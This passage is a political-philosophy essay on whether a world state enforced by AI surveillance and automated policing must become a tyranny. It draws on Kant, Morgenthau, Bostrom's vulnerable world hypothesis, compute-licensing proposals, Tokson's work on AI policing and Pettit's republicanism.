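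The argument from origins is too broad on its own, since it would also disqualify many existing nations. A better test is what people would do if the pressure stopped. If they still accepted a common court's rulings against their own side, and kept supporting the government after hearing the case against it, they would have a community, however it began. The realists' objection would then no longer apply, because the state would have the support they thought it needed.

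France faced something like this test in 1940, and the Soviet Union faced it after Gorbachev loosened control. A world ruler could run the test deliberately by allowing free speech and turning off the machines in a few provinces, but a ruler who doubted the result would have good reason not to.

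## Would a world state enforced by AI have to be a tyranny?

A world ruler who never dared to switch off AI enforcement would never learn whether anybody consented to the government. Morgenthau called a world state of that kind a totalitarian monster, and Niebuhr also feared tyranny. Their warning can mean three things, and AI does not affect them all in the same way.

### Three versions of the warning

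By one definition, such a state is a tyranny even if it rules mildly, because its subjects never consented to it and cannot remove it. The Allied armies that took over western Germany in 1945 soon allowed newspapers and elections, but they did not ask the Germans for permission, and no German could vote them out.

Another version of the argument makes a causal claim, that the force needed to control unwilling peoples will destroy their freedom, whatever the ruler intended. Suppose a ruler wants only to disarm every nation. People in some nations form parties to bring back their armies, so the ruler bans the parties. Newspapers defend the parties, so the ruler censors the newspapers, and before long the police are breaking up private meetings.

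In the 1940s, Niebuhr argued in the magazine *The Nation* with Frederick Schuman, a political scientist who, as Scheuerman notes, joined the "one-world" movement and wanted a global federal union as the ultimate goal. Niebuhr asked him whether any authority could hold such different nations together without tyrannical power. Schuman hoped for a free federation, so the worry was that holding it together would make it unfree. In *Factors of Cohesion*, a wartime article, Niebuhr also warned against treating victory over Nazi tyranny as proof that civilization was healthy.

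The remaining version is about position, since a world state leaves its subjects no outside power to flee to or ask for help. This applies even to a world state that everybody voted for, because a government that starts well can go bad later. East Germans, by contrast, had other countries to flee to. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In 1989 thousands more got out through Hungary, and their departure helped bring down the government.

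### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Kant wrote in 1795 that separate states, even with the danger of war between them, were better than one power that had absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

Scholars disagree about what Kant feared. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that he objected to forcing states into a world state, and that his ideal was a federation they joined willingly. People with no government lose little when someone forces them into a state, since even a bad state brings some law. But people who already have a state may have rights under it, which a conqueror could abolish. The objection holds even against a well-meaning conqueror of a dictatorship. The people may want to be rid of their dictator without wanting to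 join the conqueror's federation, and the conqueror has no right to decide that for them.

On this reading, Kant's fear applies by definition to a world state imposed on nations without their consent. AI doesn't change this, because drones would override a nation's consent just as infantry would.

Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and did not think this made them all despotic, since what matters is how a state governs now. Fang finds two reasons in Kant to expect a world state to govern worse than an ordinary one. A king with rivals needs money to fight them, so he has to leave merchants some freedom, which helps the public become better informed. A world ruler has no rivals and so lacks this reason to allow freedom. World affairs are also so remote from most people's lives that few would keep up the public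 discussion that restrains a government.

On Fang's reading, Kant's fear belongs to the version by position, which AI makes worse. Kant expected a world despotism to fall apart because its laws would weaken with distance. Automated enforcement would remove that weakness, since a computer in Lyon can block a payment in Lagos as easily as one next door. AI translation might help with the other problem by letting someone in Peru follow a debate in Jakarta, but it would not make them care about the debate.

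Both readings have support in Kant's text. Kleingeld's can explain why Kant kept calling a world republic right in theory, and Fang's why he worried about its size. A world state set up by conquest would face both objections, while a voluntary one would face only Fang's.

### Would better surveillance mean less force?

AI strengthens the causal version of the argument in some ways and weakens it in others. It weakens Morgenthau's prediction of a totalitarian monster in one respect. A government has a reason to ban chess clubs if it can't tell them from conspiracies, but using AI to read members' messages can remove that reason. A world state enforced by AI might therefore be a tyranny without being totalitarian, because it could tolerate a good deal of private life and even some grumbling.

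However, the state has to listen to the chess players to know that they are only playing chess. They would keep their club but might stop talking politics there.

Machines also reduce a ruler's losses from each act of repression. Kant, in *Perpetual Peace*, argued that citizens who must fight and pay for a war will think hard before starting one, whereas a king who loses nothing by it may go to war as if to a party. Much the same is true of force used at home. A ruler who sends young men to put down a rebellion has to answer to the families of those who die, and at some point it becomes easier to negotiate. If the ruler sends drones instead, fewer soldiers die and there is less reason to negotiate.

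AI probably makes rule over unwilling peoples less bloody and more intrusive. Such rule might be an improvement on earlier empires if the ruler's aims were narrow and most people put up with them, but it would still be a tyranny by definition.

AI most clearly strengthens the version about position. Rebels with no foreign refuge would have to hide in the world state's own villages, forests and crowded cities, and surveillance makes that harder. A federation could soften this by letting people move between self-governing provinces. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970, and many escaped the worst of segregation without leaving the United States. But moving to another province would not protect people from the central government, which could also stop them from buying tickets to travel there.

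### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The best argument on the other side is that humanity might not survive without this kind of enforcement. Nick Bostrom made it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which describes the wearable cameras whose cost is discussed above.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but he attributes this to luck, since nobody checks a ball's colour before drawing it.

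Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They need uranium or plutonium in forms that are very hard to make, so only governments have built them. Before anyone had done the physics, no one could have ruled out an easier method. Bostrom imagines a world where someone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. If even one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, today's world would contain 820 such people. If police stopped 99 per cent of them, about eight cities would still be destroyed.

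The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's people, or more than halving world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably stop a state. People's motives also vary so much that, for nearly any act, somebody will be willing to do it.

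Bostrom concentrates on the other two weaknesses because it would be very hard to suppress a dangerous technology everywhere or to make everybody's motives safe. Preventive policing good enough to catch almost every attempt would stop the man building a weapon from metal and glass. But some governments would not police their own people, and some weapons might tempt governments to strike first, so the world would also need global governance that could make states comply.

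He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he takes the danger of abuse seriously. In his imagined system, software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide people's identities until investigators need them, while AI and human overseers watch the officers. He also suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and letting each official see only what the task requires. He argues that a careful system built in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, because the alternative could be a careless one built in the panic after a disaster.

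That last point is a strong one. Governments do grab new powers after attacks, and they seldom design them well in the first weeks.

Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, so the argument supports spending money on finding out, and perhaps on being able to act quickly, more than it supports monitoring everyone now. Many dangerous technologies also have a bottleneck that is easier to monitor than eight billion people. Uranium enrichment plants are large, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for. Total surveillance is necessary only for a weapon that anyone can make from ordinary materials and that no defence can blunt.

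According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan is particularly concerned that fear of catastrophe will lead governments to adopt policies, such as widespread surveillance, that a totalitarian movement could then take over. He estimates that having only one country would add 20 percentage points to the chance of lasting totalitarian rule. If such rule is as bad as the catastrophe Bostrom fears, a world government would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 points to be worth the risk.

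A world tyranny might well be worse than some of the catastrophes it would prevent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. People might never recover from a tyranny that could detect every attempt to end it. But some catastrophes would leave nobody alive to recover, and even a bad government might be worth having to prevent those.

Bostrom's argument can therefore justify accepting a risk of tyranny, if the danger is real and nothing gentler will work. It doesn't show that the resulting government would be free. People might consent to a world police to save their lives, but to stay free they would also need a way to dismiss it once the danger had passed.

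### An authority with a few rules

A gentler possibility is an authority that enforces only a few rules, such as limits on nuclear weapons or on the largest AI training runs, and leaves everything else to existing states. The realists liked this idea. Scheuerman reports that by 1960 Morgenthau had enthusiastically endorsed an international agency with far-reaching powers over nuclear energy and nuclear weapons production. Morgenthau also admired the political scientist David Mitrany, who wanted to attach international authority to particular activities instead of territories. States would work together on practical tasks, and a wider community might grow out of that cooperation.

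Machines already do much of the checking for one such rule, the ban on nuclear tests. The monitoring network has about 300 stations, which pick up shock waves in the ground, sea and air, as well as traces of radioactive material. It detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, but the organization that runs it could not prevent them because it has no power to compel anyone.

An authority that only inspects, like this one, is not a world state. An authority that could send drones to destroy an American data centre, and defeat the American forces defending it, would effectively be one, even if it enforced few rules. An authority that licensed AI chips would fall between the two. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, and an authority that issued the licences could halt a forbidden training run without an army. But it would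 hold only one of a world state's powers, and a country could escape it by making its own chips.

Such an authority would need less community than a full world state because it would not have to tax anyone or decide who could settle where, and most people would never meet its inspectors. It would still require governments to give up what many of them consider essential to their safety, so it would need considerable trust among the major powers. The agreement of governments also would not amount to the consent of their peoples, since about half the world's countries are autocracies, according to figures from the research institute V-Dem cited by 80,000 Hours.

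Keeping the list of rules short is the harder problem. As technology improves, the authority may need more power to do the same job. For example, a rule might ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a run would occupy roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, and a building full of chips is hard to hide. But if better methods cut the computing power needed for an equally capable model by two-thirds every year, about 120 chips would be enough after five years, and one or two after nine. To keep preventing the same model, the authority would have to go from inspecting a few dozen data centres to inspecting the computers on people's desks. A limit on nuclear weapons is easier to keep narrow, because a bomb will always need uranium or plutonium.

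Officials also find new uses for the tools they already have. In 2020 Singapore's government assured people that it would use data from its Covid-19 app only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Courts can broaden a mandate too. The American constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court decided that this power covered wheat a farmer in Ohio grew to feed his own animals.

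Some designs would make this kind of growth harder. Arms-control researchers have built instruments that examine a nuclear warhead and show only a green or red light, so inspectors can confirm that the warhead is real without learning how it works. A similar device could report how many chips a building was using but not what they were calculating. An authority that had only such devices would be poorly equipped to act as a secret police, though it could ask for more intrusive ones.

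Its powers could also expire unless the members renewed them. This protection is weaker than it looks, because frightened legislators tend to renew such powers. The American law that allows warrantless collection of foreigners' messages had an expiry date, and Congress extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

The surest protection is for member states to keep enough armed force to defy the authority if it exceeds its mandate. People would then also have somewhere to flee, which answers the warning that a world state would leave no refuge. But a country strong enough to resist an abusive authority is also strong enough to break the rules of a proper one, so any workable design could only partly protect the authority and its members from each other.

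### Could AI policing make a democracy less free?

A world state could also begin as a democracy and become authoritarian as it automated its police. Tokson (2025) argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that AI law enforcement pushes existing democracies in this direction. He writes mainly about American cities, where police already use face recognition, linked camera networks and a few robots.

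Part of the argument is that a mayor or sheriff with automated police needs fewer people's cooperation to control a town. Tokson's example of what would be lost is from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops into the National Assembly. Staff barricaded the doors, and an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked him whether he was ashamed of himself. The soldier backed down. Within hours the Assembly voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way. A robot would not have felt shame or told a journalist about its orders afterwards.

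Tokson also describes how surveillance could make ordinary laws dangerous. Almost everybody speeds or jaywalks occasionally. If cameras record every offence, police have grounds to arrest nearly anyone, and under American law an arrest lets them search the person and often the car. They could then single out the mayor's critics for arrest without breaking any law. A world state could likewise use a full record of everyone's small offences to punish its opponents, without needing political laws.

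Evidence that this happens in democracies is thin. Tokson cites early findings that fewer people protest after public safety agencies buy AI surveillance. The best evidence of this kind, from Beraja and colleagues, comes from China, which was not a democracy to begin with. Their later work on the international trade in surveillance AI found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest, and that the buyers' political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. But these governments may already have been becoming more repressive when they bought the equipment. Several well-established democracies have used face recognition for years, and nobody has shown that it turned one into a dictatorship.

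The argument about enforcers also concerns machines that police don't have yet. Tokson mentions a patrol robot that New York tried and a robot dog that can open doors, but neither could have cleared the South Korean parliament. The danger he describes is plausible, and it would grow with each job that machines took over. For now, the number of human officers limits what an American mayor could do.

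His remedies rely on courts. Judges would let police search camera footage only after someone had reported a crime, perhaps only a serious one, and would stop AI systems from generating crime reports themselves. Robots could never use deadly force to protect themselves, since they are property, and in most other cases a human operator would have to direct the use of deadly force. Local civilian boards could decide which crimes AI may police.

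These limits could work in a country where officials obey judges. To remain free, a world state would need the limits in place before it automated its police, because afterwards its judges might have no one to enforce their rulings if the government ignored them.

### Machines that obey a constitution

The machines might provide that protection. Developers already train some models to refuse certain orders. A world state could build enforcers that obeyed its constitution over any official and refused to fire on peaceful crowds or arrest members of parliament.

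In some ways machines would be better than soldiers. The South Korean soldier backed down because a brave woman embarrassed him, and another soldier might have shot her. South Korea's constitution requires the president to end martial law when a majority of the Assembly asks for it, so a machine built to follow that constitution would refuse to block the vote. Every copy would refuse, so the president could not replace it with a more obedient one.

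But somebody has to decide what the constitution requires. Yoon claimed his decree was lawful, and the Constitutional Court did not remove him from office until April 2025, four months later. The machines at the doors would have had to decide that night. Kant defined despotism as a government carrying out laws it has itself decreed, and a system that enforced its own interpretation of the constitution would come close to that. The state could have the machines wait for a court order, as long as the court could meet quickly and the machines could recognize a genuine ruling.

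A constitution can also permit terrible things. Slavery was legal in much of the United States until 1865, and in the 1850s some northern juries refused to convict people who had plainly broken the law by helping slaves escape. Machines that enforced the law faithfully would have sent the escaped slaves back. Giving the machines moral values as well as a constitution might prevent this, but people would then depend on whoever chose those values.

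That dependence worries the political philosophers known as republicans (the name has nothing to do with the American party). In the version of republicanism that Philip Pettit has done most to develop, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still not free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow, and so the slave has to keep him in a good mood.

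Suppose five engineers can rewrite the enforcers' constitution but are decent people who never do it. By the republican standard, eight billion people would still be unfree, since all their rights would depend on the engineers' goodwill. The machines' perfect obedience to the rules would make this worse, because if the engineers did change the rules, there would be no human soldiers who might hesitate to enforce them.

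The state could try to avoid the objection by making the constitution impossible to change, so that no living person would be the master. But then people would have no way to correct a mistake or remove a bad law, and unless each generation happened to agree with the founders, they would live under a tyranny of the dead. And whoever reinterpreted the constitution as conditions changed would become the new master.

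Pettit argues that an ordinary government's power to change the rules doesn't dominate people if they share control over it equally and can effectively contest its use. For the machines, this might mean accepting a new rule only after a world parliament had passed it, the voters had approved it and courts in most regions had confirmed that the vote was fair. Each region would need engineers who could inspect the software, so that nobody had to take the central government's word for what the machines would do. A state that worked like this would not by definition be a tyranny, although its citizens would still have nowhere else to go if it failed.

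The machines could enforce the result of a vote even in regions that had voted against it, but they could not make the losers regard the vote as fair, or stop a permanent majority from using every vote against the same minority. If half the world expected to lose every time, its formal share of control would give it no real influence. For the arrangement to protect everyone, majorities would have to limit their demands and minorities would need some chance of winning later. Morgenthau thought these expectations of justice kept the peace inside a nation, but he could not find them in the world as a whole.
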